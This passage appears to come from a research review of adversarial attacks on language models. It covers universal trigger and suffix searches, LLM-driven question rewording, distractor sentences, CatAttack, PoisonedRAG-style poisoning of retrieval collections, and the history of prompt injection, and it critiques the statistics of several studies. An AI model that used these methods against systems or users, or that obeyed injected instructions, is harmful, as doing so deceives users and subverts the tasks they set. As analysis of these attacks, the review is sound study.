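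Whole words were much harder to change without changing the meaning. The researchers required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and they ruled out changes to common function words. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 film reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoided this problem by adding words to the text and leaving the original words unchanged, as Jia and Liang had done. They also changed the beam search to check actual losses. For reading-comprehension models, their program keeps five versions of the added text. At each position, it tries the 20 tokens with the lowest estimated losses in all five versions and runs the model on the resulting sequences, of which there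 are at most 100. It keeps the five with the lowest actual loss and moves one position to the right. Keeping several versions helped considerably on reading comprehension but did little for classification.

### One trigger for every input

A distractor sentence works on one question. Wallace and colleagues looked for a universal trigger, a fixed string that would have the same effect on any input. If *t* is an input drawn from a collection 𝒯, *ỹ* is the answer the attacker wants, and *f* is the model, the best trigger is

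$$\underset{t_{adv}}{\arg\min} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \big[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t)) \big]$$

The semicolon means that the trigger *t_adv* is joined to the input, and the expectation 𝔼 is an average over inputs. In practice, the program averages the gradients over a batch of examples and uses that average in the replacement formula. The search happens once, and afterwards anyone with the trigger can use it without access to the model.

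SNLI is an inference test in which a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Placing the word "championship" in front of the second sentence lowered the average accuracy of three models on entailment examples from 89.94% to 0.55%. The researchers used only two of these models in the search, but the third model's accuracy also fell, from 90.88% to 0.77%.

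One word could do this because the models had learned which words tend to accompany which labels. Wallace and colleagues measured these associations with pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word)\, p(class)}$$

The score is positive when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction of any word in the second sentences, and adding it made one model label 99.43% of entailment examples as contradictions. An attacker could use these associations to choose words without computing gradients. Adding "tv", chosen only for its high score, lowered the same model's accuracy on entailment examples to 1.45%.

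The objection to synonym attacks applies to some of these errors too. A sentence that begins with "nobody" may no longer follow from the first sentence, in which case the model is right to change its answer. The effect of "tv" is much harder to explain this way.

### Triggers in SQuAD

For SQuAD, the researchers chose a false answer for each type of question and searched for words to put around it. They placed the whole trigger before every paragraph and counted a success only when the model returned exactly the false answer. One trigger for "when" questions has "its time about" before the false answer "january 2014" and "when may did british" after it. With this trigger, BiDAF returned "january 2014" for 44.0% of the "when" questions in the development set, compared with 28.6% with the date alone.

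The table gives success rates in percent. The search used only BiDAF, so the last three columns measure transfer.

| Question | False answer alone, BiDAF | Full trigger, BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo embeddings | BiDAF reading characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Why | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |

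The triggers exploit the type-matching shortcut that made AddSent effective. Changing the date to "april 2015" without a new search slightly raised the attack's success rate against BiDAF, to 45.3%, and putting "jeff dean" in the "who" trigger worked in 40.8% of cases. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, success on "who", "when" and "where" rose to 100%, because the question now indicated only the type of answer. Simple word associations explain less here than in SNLI. Surrounding "january 2014" with words that often appear near dates gave a success rate of 29.1%, hardly better than the date alone.

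The paper's abstract gives a figure of 72% for "why" questions, while the table gives 31.6% for BiDAF and 49.7% for the ELMo version. The 72% matches a separate experiment in which the researchers deleted words from the trigger while querying the ELMo version and kept the most successful form, which reached 72.9%. The higher figure is therefore for a trigger adapted to one model through black-box queries, and it was measured on only 155 questions.

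The triggers transferred unevenly to other models, partly because the search fitted quirks of the particular BiDAF model. Wallace and colleagues trained a second copy from a different random starting point and searched for triggers that worked on both. For "who", "when" and "where" questions, this raised seven of the nine success rates against other models. For example, success on "where" questions against the ELMo version rose from 5.9% to 30.7%, while success against BiDAF itself fell a little.

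The researchers also found triggers for models that generate free text. After a nonsense sequence of six tokens, the smallest version of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produced explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same sequence produced 58 such samples from a larger version that they had not used in the search. Researchers later extended gradient search to chat models, notably with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

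### Newer gradient searches

Much of the recent work changes how the program handles the jump between tokens. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, postpone the jump until the end. During the search, each position in their suffix holds a weighted mixture of all tokens. The weight of token *v* at position *k* is

$$P_{k,v} = \frac{\exp\big((W_{k,v} + g_{k,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{u} \exp\big((W_{k,u} + g_{k,u})/\tau\big)}$$

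Here *W* is an adjustable score for each token, *g* is random noise that makes the search try different tokens, and a lower temperature τ concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. In the two-dimensional example, equal weights on (0, 1) and (1, 2) give the point (0.5, 1.5). No token has that embedding, but the model can still compute with it, so the program can adjust the scores in small steps. At the end, it picks the highest-scoring token at each position. The program is not allowed to use tokens that name an answer, because a suffix containing "yes" could succeed trivially.

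Soor and colleagues report that a single suffix of 4 to 10 tokens lowered accuracy across five tasks, and that suffixes found on one model also worked on others. All three models they tested were small, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and some performed poorly even without an attack. TinyLlama, given no examples, scored 45% on a two-way sentiment test before any attack, which is no better than guessing. A further drop would be little evidence of an attack's strength.

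*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) aims to speed up GCG by replacing its backward pass with a prediction of the gradient from the model's internal state. It still uses exact forward passes to choose among the candidates.

### Searching without gradients

Gradients matter less than the early results might suggest. In the film-review test, Arockiaraj and colleagues also drew triggers at random and kept those with the best loss. This lowered the classifier's accuracy on favourable reviews to 11%, compared with 9% for gradient search. On unfavourable reviews, random search lowered accuracy to 20% and gradient search lowered it to 9%.

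However, these triggers were mostly opinion words, such as "lifeless". Writing "bad" three times, with no search, cut accuracy on favourable reviews to 38%, and a person might also hesitate over a review that opens this way. Wallace and colleagues had excluded opinion words from their own sentiment attack and still lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1% with three unrelated words. That result is better evidence of a fault in the model.

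Arockiaraj and colleagues also tried to make triggers readable. They kept only phrases with common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalised those to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. The readable triggers were no less effective, reducing accuracy on favourable reviews to 4%, but they were plain insults.

Two attacks that try to avoid changing the correct answer provide stronger evidence for black-box search. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) searches for short suffixes using only the probabilities that a commercial model returns. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) has one language model reword questions until another answers wrongly. The table compares both attacks with gradient search.

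| | Gradient search | Black-box word search | Search by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Wallace and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
| Access needed | Weights of the target or a similar model | Probability of each answer | Probability of a chosen wrong answer |
| Amount of searching | For each added token, one gradient calculation and up to 100 sequences to test on a batch | Up to 2,000 queries for one document, or about 50,000 for a universal suffix | About 30 rounds of rewording for most models |
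| Readability | Mostly nonsense | Odd but partly readable phrases | Ordinary sentences |
| Reuse | New inputs, and to some extent new models | New inputs, and to some extent new tasks | New search for each question |

Liu and colleagues attacked Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe. A developer gives Jev a question with fixed options, and it returns a probability for each option rather than writing text. In 10,240 tests, ready-made instructions to give the wrong answer, like those used in prompt injection, changed none of its correct answers.

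The search began with a short phrase. In each round, the program made 64 new suffixes by inserting, deleting or swapping words, queried Jev about them, and kept the best 16. It ranked suffixes mainly by the probability of the wrong answer, minus 0.0025 for every token. Because Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, the program repeated each apparent success three times and accepted it only if at least two of the repeats worked. It also avoided every word that named the subject of the question, so that a suffix could not change the right answer. When the question was whether a text is about sport, for example, the suffix could not contain "team" or "league".

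Across nine datasets, this search changed Jev's answer on 58 of 180 documents. A search of 2,000 queries on an email took about two minutes and cost about $0.10. To find universal suffixes, the researchers scored each candidate by its average effect on ten documents. One suffix per dataset changed the answers on 114 of 264 documents not used in the search, or 43%, while a neutral note changed none. The universal suffixes did better overall than the searches on single documents, but the search for them had a much larger budget.

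Most of the suffixes resembled a question about whether the negative answer was accurate, and none gave a command. They depended on exact wording, and when the researchers altered them, they worked on at most 4% of the documents.

One suffix, found with a question about computer science papers, changed 90% to 100% of the answers in five other tasks, such as sorting news stories and patents, but the average across all 72 pairings of a suffix with a different task was 18% of answers changed. Still, an attacker needs only one suffix that transfers well, and can look for it on a task where queries are easy to make.

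### Rewording by another language model

Nonsense triggers are easy to notice, and few users would write one. Liang and colleagues wanted questions a person might ask. In their example, a request for the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p* becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

One language model proposes rewordings of a multiple-choice question. The program keeps those that make the target model more likely to choose a particular wrong option, and a second language model checks that they preserve the original meaning and answer. The best rewordings that pass go into the next round.

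The researchers ran this search on 347 exam questions for which every target model had ranked the correct option highest. They counted a success when the model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation at least once in 30 tries. With rewording, the success rate was 81% for Llama 3 8B and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Thirty tries with the original questions gave 64% and 10%, so most successes on Llama 3 did not require an attack.

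GCG did worse than the original questions, at 10% and 0.6%. It starts by adding a meaningless suffix, which made the chosen wrong option so much less likely that the search never made up for the drop. This result on one task doesn't show that gradient search is weak in general, since Wallace and colleagues used it successfully.

The checking model found a change of meaning in almost all of GCG's questions. It found none in the reworded questions, but it had already removed any rewording it thought had changed the meaning. Two people reviewed a sample of the rewordings it had accepted, and one rejected 23% while the other rejected 32%. Some of the answers counted as wrong may therefore be reasonable answers to questions whose meaning had changed.

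## Have retraining and larger models cured the weakness?

In 2017, Jia and Liang tried the obvious remedy for distractor sentences, which is to train a system on paragraphs that contain them. Paying crowdworkers to edit a distractor for every training question would have cost too much, so they used the unedited sentences from AddSent's automatic steps. They trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original data plus copies with these distractors added, and another on the original data alone.

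They then tested both models on AddSent and on a variant called AddSentMod, which uses different false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean", and puts the distractor at the beginning of the paragraph instead of the end. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Test | Trained on original data | Trained with distractors added |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
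| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered most of the points lost to AddSent but only about five of the 41 lost to the variant. Jia and Liang suspected that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers AddSent usually proposed. The variant changes both the position of the added sentence and the false answers, so the test doesn't show how much each change mattered.

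With images, researchers can generate new adversarial examples against the current model at every step of training. Jia and Liang considered this infeasible for text, because the only available attacks were slow. They therefore trained their model on a fixed set of distractors, all generated by the same method.

### More varied and more difficult training questions

One response was to vary the distractors used in retraining. In 2018, Yicheng Wang and Mohit Bansal placed them at random positions and drew the false answers from a much larger pool. Their retrained model held up better against several kinds of distractor.

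Another response was to change the test. SQuAD 2.0, also from 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, although it contains a phrase that looks like an answer. A system that always returns the best-matching phrase gets all of these wrong. One strong system scored 86 F1 on the first version of SQuAD but 66 on the second.

Max Bartolo and colleagues went further in 2020 by having people write questions while a model tried to answer them. Writers succeeded only when the model failed. The team built three sets of questions, against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT. When they trained RoBERTa on the questions BiDAF had failed, it scored 39.9 F1 on questions it could not answer after training on SQuAD alone. Training on the questions RoBERTa itself had failed gave 41.0. Questions written against a weaker model were therefore almost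 as useful for training RoBERTa as those written against RoBERTa itself, but in both cases it still failed on more than half of the hard questions.

### A near-perfect score on AddSent

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, went back to training on AddSent's own distractors, using versions of the language model ELECTRA with 14 million and 110 million parameters. The table gives exact-match scores.

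| Model and training | AddSent | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Small, SQuAD only | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| Small, 20% AddSent examples | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| Larger, SQuAD only | 68.90 | 85.46 |
| Larger, 20% AddSent examples | 88.43 | 89.97 |
| Larger, with extra training on rival answers | 89.89 | 90.73 |

The small model's gain came with a 15-point loss on ordinary questions. When AddSent examples made up half of its training data, its scores on both tests fell to about 45. The larger model improved on both tests, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh concluded that the small one lacked the capacity to learn both kinds of material.

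The extra training in the last row is aimed at one half of the old shortcut, which was to accept any phrase of the right type. If the answer is a date, a program finds up to five other dates in the paragraph and treats them as rivals. The model gives each phrase a score *S*, the sum of its scores for starting and ending the answer there. Training then lowers the loss

$$-\log \frac{\exp(S_{correct})}{\exp(S_{correct}) + \sum_{i} \exp(S_{rival,i})}$$

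With one rival, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.31 when the correct date scores one point higher, so training pushes the correct date's score above its rival's. Nearly all of the 21-point gain came from the AddSent examples themselves, and this loss added only 1.5 points.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh do not explain how they separated training examples from test examples, so it is unclear how much of that gain is real. They mention 1,779 AddSent examples for training, but some of their error counts cover 3,560, about twice as many. Jia and Liang made distractors for 1,000 questions, with up to five versions per question, so a set of 3,560 must repeat many questions. If Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh split the set by example rather than by question, the model trained on some of the test questions, with the same paragraph and answer and only a different distractor.

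The rise on ordinary questions is also in doubt, because the model may have been trained on the questions used to test it. The researchers measured the ordinary score of 90.73 on SQuAD's development set, which is also the source of AddSent's questions. They report training on 10,570 ordinary SQuAD questions, exactly the size of the development set. The match may be a coincidence, and they give the same number elsewhere as the size of the whole training mixture.

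Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not test the model on an unfamiliar kind of distractor. When they trained a version on four additional kinds, including negated statements and misleading numbers, its AddSent score dropped from 88.43 to 86.12. They took this as evidence that variety in training helps little. But a test made only of AddSent distractors can't show a benefit against other kinds, and Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF would also have looked nearly cured on it. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh list tests on other datasets, including Bartolo's questions and SQuAD 2.0, as future work.

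### Ordinary edits to Wikipedia

Ordinary editing also changes text, without any attacker. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) took paragraphs from nine reading tests based on Wikipedia and used the articles' edit histories to pair each paragraph with an edited version. They kept a pair if all the accepted answers to at least one question still appeared in the edited version, then compared 42 models on the two versions.

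Sixteen of these were older models of the BERT family, which answer by picking a span from the paragraph. The edits barely affected them, lowering their F1 scores by at most 1% on the original SQuAD and at most 3.06% on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. These are relative changes, so a 1% fall from a score of 90 is 0.9 points.

The failures had little to do with whether an edit improved the article. Copy-editing contributed to more than 40% of them, while vandalism sometimes helped a model find the answer. The position of the edit mattered more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where models stayed correct, but only 34.5% of cases where a model failed. People who checked 210 of the failures judged that 86% of the questions were still answerable and that the edit had made the rest unanswerable.

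To test large models, Wu and colleagues first searched for questions on which edits had caused the older models to fail. They marked a reply correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere. The table shows some results on the 234 questions they selected from the original SQuAD.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 85.9 | −7.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0 | 83.3 | −8.5% |
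| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.3 | 81.6 | −11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 73.9 | −15.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 82.1 | 68.4 | −16.7% |

On a similar set from SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4o lost 6.2% and Falcon 7B lost 28.3%. Larger models did not always lose less. Qwen2.5 14B lost more than its 7B version on the first set, and Llama 3.1 8B lost more than the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. These figures show that large models share some weaknesses with their predecessors, but the losses are much larger than a typical edit would cause, because the researchers chose the questions for their difficulty.

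On the other seven datasets, which did not involve this selection, 13 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters lost an average of 3.9% on yes-or-no questions and 11% to 13% on the three sets that people had written to beat a model. The largest average loss, 22.2%, was on DROP, a test that requires counting and arithmetic. This is also the least trustworthy figure, because an edit can change how many touchdowns a paragraph describes while the old number still appears somewhere in the text, and the human check of validity covered only SQuAD 2.0.

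Wu and colleagues also retrained six of the older models with edited paragraphs. Before retraining, the edits reduced the F1 score of DistilBERT, the weakest model, by 32% on the selected SQuAD questions. Afterward they reduced it by 18%, but mostly because its score on unedited paragraphs had fallen by seven points. Its score on edited paragraphs rose by about four. DeBERTa, a stronger model, gained three points on edited paragraphs and lost less than one on unedited ones, and RoBERTa got slightly worse on both.

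Training on artificial noise, such as altered characters and swapped words, also helped models handle real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits did. So the protection can carry over from one kind of change to another, which Jia and Liang had hardly seen. But these changes are mild, and none of them adds a false answer.

### CatAttack and the sentence about cats

By 2025, the leading systems were reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for irrelevant sentences that would make such models get mathematics problems wrong. Their method, CatAttack, became widely known for finding one such sentence, which says that cats sleep for most of their lives.

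Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the researchers used a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, to search for attacks and hoped the results would transfer to the related reasoning model, DeepSeek R1. They started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong. For each of the remaining 1,618, GPT-4o added text before or after the problem, V3 answered, and a judge model compared the answer with the correct one. If V3 was right, GPT-4o revised the text and tried again, up to 20 times.

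V3 eventually failed on 574 problems, or 35%. Since chance errors add up over repeated tries, this figure probably includes some mistakes that the added text did not cause.

R1 then answered 114 of the 574 altered problems wrongly, a transfer rate of about 20%. The researchers had removed the problems that V3 could not solve, but they report no similar step for R1, so it may have failed on some of these even without the added text. When they checked the 114 by hand, only 60% of the altered problems had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 genuine errors, about one for every ten attacks that had worked on V3.

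From these cases Rajeev and colleagues picked three suffixes that don't depend on the problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact about cats, and a question about whether the answer might be around 175. They added each to 225 new problems and compared the error rates with those for the unaltered problems. They also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table gives each error rate as a multiple of the model's usual rate, assuming the paper reports its results in the same order as it lists the suffixes.

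| Added text | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggestion of 175 | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

### What the 300% means

R1 normally failed on 1.5% of the problems, and its combined error rate with the suffixes was 4.5%. The rate tripled, which is an increase of 200%, or three percentage points, but the abstract describes an increase of more than 300%. That would require an error rate above 6%. On 225 problems, 1.5% is three or four errors and 4.5% is about ten.

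The combined figure counts a problem if any of the three suffixes led to a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to fail. Rajeev and colleagues compare this with a "random success rate" measured over ten runs per problem. They do not define the term further, but it appears to be the average error rate for a single run. If three useless suffixes each left the error rate at 1.5%, and the errors were independent, the combined figure would be

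$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

The reported result is almost exactly that. A model tends to fail repeatedly on the same difficult problems, so its errors are not fully independent, and useless suffixes would give a figure between 1.5% and 4.4%. A fair baseline would pose each problem three times without a suffix and count it as a failure if any answer was wrong. Without that baseline, the tripled error rate is weak evidence that the suffixes have any effect.

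The results for single suffixes avoid this difficulty and show smaller effects. According to the abstract, adding the sentence about cats to any problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. In the table, it has no effect on R1 and raises the distilled model's errors by about a quarter. No single suffix more than doubled either model's errors, even if the results were listed in a different order. Only the combined figures show more than a doubling, so the abstract may have attributed the combined effect of three sentences to one. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeated the confusion by linking the tripled error rates to phrases like the one about cats.

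The question about 175 is the most convincing of the three. It isn't really irrelevant, because it is a false hint from the person asking, and a student might also give it some weight. In one geometry problem, R1 normally found the correct length, 61. With the suffix added, it worked through a series of contradictions and chose 175 on the grounds that the problem had suggested it. Its reply grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420.

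Longer replies were a common side effect. Replies grew to more than 1.5 times their original length on 28% of the altered problems for R1 and 26.4% for OpenAI's o1. Rajeev and colleagues do not report how much the length varies between two runs on the same unaltered problem, so the size of this effect is also uncertain.

The work later appeared at COLM, a conference on language models, according to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* in July 2025. Its accompanying code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, includes settings for a larger test with 1,000 school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection and six runs per suffix. The code prints accuracy with and without each suffix, which is the most important comparison. It still defines the attack success rate as a multiple of the usual error rate, so a doubling looks the same whether errors are common or very rare.

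### Irrelevant text and current models

A study of newer models shows what a better baseline looks like. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam and trivia questions. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different passages twice each. For question *i*, let Δ*ᵢ* be the change in the share of correct answers. The average of Δ*ᵢ* over all *N* questions is the usual measure of harm. They added a second measure, instability, which ignores the direction of the change:

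$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If the extra text lowers the score on one question from 90% to 50% and raises the score on another from 50% to 90%, the average change is zero and the instability is 40 percentage points. A third measure is the average drop among the tenth of questions with the largest drops.

Both new measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect, because two sets of 20 random tries never give exactly the same share for every question. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to the plain questions and treated some of them as answers to questions with added text. They then subtracted the estimate from the measures. CatAttack's combined figure needed the same kind of correction. The table shows corrected results, in percent, for MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

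| Model | Usual accuracy | Average change | Instability | Drop in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Irrelevant text now barely lowers the average accuracy of the best of these models. AddCommon's ten meaningless words lowered the scores of 2017 systems by about 30 points, but an attacker had chosen those words for their effect, while the passages here are random. The remaining harm is concentrated in a few questions. When GPT-5.4 did worse on an MMLU-Pro question, the new mistake was usually a calculation error.

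Which questions suffer depends almost entirely on the model. The changes on MMLU-Pro had a correlation of 0.00 across pairs of models. Changes in either direction were somewhat more likely on questions that a model was already unsure about, but not on questions that judges found ambiguous. An attacker therefore can't expect a random passage that makes one model answer wrongly to do the same to another. AddAny's word sequences also rarely transferred between models.

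*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that irrelevant rules had a similarly uneven effect on models with public weights. It used logic puzzles that always took four steps to solve and surrounded the relevant rules with more and more irrelevant ones. Several models, including Gemma 3 27B and the small Qwen3.5 9B, still solved every puzzle with 128 irrelevant rules present. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64 of them.

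### Misleading passages in retrieval systems

Text that resembles an answer is still far more harmful than text unrelated to the question. This difference matters most in retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the model's context. Anyone who can add a page to the collection can therefore get a passage into that context.

A planted passage works only if the search retrieves it and the model then uses it to answer. PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024, meets these two requirements separately. In its black-box form, one part of the passage repeats the question so that the search ranks it highly, and the other, written by a language model, supports the false answer. With five planted passages for each targeted question in a collection of millions, the attack produced the chosen false answer about 90% of the time.

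Unlike Jia and Liang's distractors, these texts may openly contradict the truth. A person who saw only the retrieved passages could be deceived too, so the result reflects the risk of trusting an open collection as much as how well a model reads.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared the effects of misleading and random text on reasoning models from 2025. They took 11 tests and added either a random document, a random chat history, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On MultihopRAG, a retrieval test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0 with no added text, 81.0 with a random document and 33.0 with a misleading passage. On Musique, another retrieval test, its score fell from 87.3 to 37.4. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b usually scored lower than Gemini, but it lost only about 5 points on MultihopRAG and 21 on Musique.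 On a third test, SealQA, Gemini lost less than 2 points, while gpt-oss-120b lost 23.

The headline result, a drop of up to 80%, depends partly on how Lee and colleagues averaged the scores. They combined the 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The 80% drop was for a small version of DeepSeek R1, whose score on one customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its drop is about 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall drop under misleading passages is large by either method, at 38% with the harmonic mean and 29% with the ordinary average.

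They also tried to remove the weakness by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on questions with distractors and hints. With misleading passages present, its combined score was 24.6 before training. Training it to imitate good answers lowered the score to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers, raised it to 31.5, and an additional reward for picking out the helpful information during reasoning raised it to 33.4. The training questions were different from the test questions, but the same procedure had generated the misleading passages for both. This experiment, too, therefore leaves open whether the gain would survive a new kind of distractor, the question raised by AddSentMod in 2017.

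### Does longer reasoning help?

A model that reasons before it answers has more opportunity to detect irrelevant or false sentences. In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, which they had not specially trained to resist the attacks. Some attacks were meant to make the models give a wrong result in arithmetic, and others altered web pages that the models read to answer factual questions. As the models used more computation for reasoning, the attacks generally succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

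Zhang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped less with their meaningless passages, reducing the instability but not removing it. Lee and colleagues instead found that, with theirs, accuracy fell as the models' reasoning grew longer. The models also paid disproportionate attention to the distractor's words, especially before wrong answers. The link between longer reasoning and lower accuracy may come partly from the questions themselves, since difficult problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

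*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this ambiguity by using simple tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, including counting questions surrounded by distracting details. The result may differ from OpenAI's because the added text is of a different kind. An order to report a false sum visibly conflicts with the task, so longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reject it. A plausible but useless fact creates no such conflict, and a model that reasons for longer may end up using it, as R1 did with the suggestion of 175.

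A newer model shows the same pattern with typing errors. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with and without its reasoning mode on samples of 100 questions. Both modes scored roughly 91% on clean text. When the questions contained the kind of errors people make when typing in a hurry, the reasoning mode's accuracy fell by 14.7 points on average, more than that of any other leading system in the comparison. Accuracy fell most on school mathematics problems and least on yes-or-no reading questions.

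## How did misleading text become prompt injection?

Distractors and irrelevant facts change the evidence that a model reads but leave its task alone. Prompt injection changes the task. An invented paragraph shows the difference:

> The Alder Bridge opened in 1931. Ruth Hale designed it, and about 12,000 cars cross it every day.

Suppose a user asks a system when the Alder Bridge opened, and the system answers from a paragraph that gives the date. An attacker adds the sentence "The Elm Bridge opened in 1958." The paragraph now contains two dates, and a system that only matches words may return the wrong one. The added sentence offers a second possible answer, which a careful reader rejects because it describes another bridge.

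Now suppose the attacker adds "Who designed the Alder Bridge?" instead. A model that replies "Ruth Hale" has read the paragraph correctly but answered the attacker's question. The added text now competes with the user's instruction. Reading the facts more carefully does not help, because the model has to identify who wrote each part of its input.

BiDAF could hardly make the second mistake, because it took the question and the paragraph as separate inputs and treated everything in the paragraph as text to search. An instruction-following model receives both in one sequence of tokens, and its developers have trained it to carry out requests it finds there.

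Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, ran this kind of test on eight models. They took 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, including SQuAD, and added a second question to the end of the paragraph that came with each one. The paragraph contained the answers to both questions. They put the user's question before the paragraph and used a system prompt to tell the models to ignore any instructions in the paragraph.

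The researchers scored each reply twice, against the answer to the user's question (Adv) and against the answer to the planted one (Adv′). They combined the two scores in an instruction discrimination rate:

$$\text{IDR} = \frac{\text{Adv}}{\text{Adv} + \text{Adv}'}$$

A model that scores 60 on the users' questions and 20 on the planted ones has a rate of 0.75. Misreading the paragraph only lowers the first score, while answering the planted question also raises the second, so the second score helps distinguish the two failures.

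GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 resisted prompt injection much better than the six models with public weights. A model's skill at following instructions did not reliably predict its resistance. Zephyr 7B resisted least, although it had beaten many larger models on a test of that skill. The weaker models seemed to answer whichever question came last, and most models did better when the user's question came after the paragraph.

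Li and colleagues then preceded the planted question with an instruction to disregard the earlier text. This hurt the three most resistant models most and barely affected the weakest, whose scores also had less room to fall. The results suggest two separate faults. Some models respond to the most recent text, while others process the whole prompt but follow an instruction to change tasks.

### The GPT-3 demonstrations of 2022

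Practitioners found this weakness in GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI let other companies build into their products. Preamble privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

In early September, several of Preamble's staff helped publish a paper describing the attack as a new kind of adversarial example. In *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, Branch, Cefalu and colleagues (2022) gave models a classification task and added an instruction to ignore the task and assign a false label. In their example, GPT-3 gave the false label a probability nearly 14 percentage points higher than the true one.

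They also tried 40 such orders on BERT and two related models. They report an "injection accuracy" of 42.5% for BERT and 67.5% for each of the other two, apparently the share of answers that changed. These three models fill in missing words and had no training in following instructions. Their answers may have changed because of the extra words, whatever they meant.

The attack became widely known on 11 September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate English text into French. The text contained an order to ignore this task and give a taunting phrase as the translation. GPT-3 should have translated the order into French, but it gave the phrase instead. It still did so after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model.

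The software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL is a language for sending commands to a database. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a username. If the visitor types a character that marks the end of the username and then a command, the database runs that command too. Applications built on GPT-3 had the same weakness because they pasted the user's text into a longer prompt.

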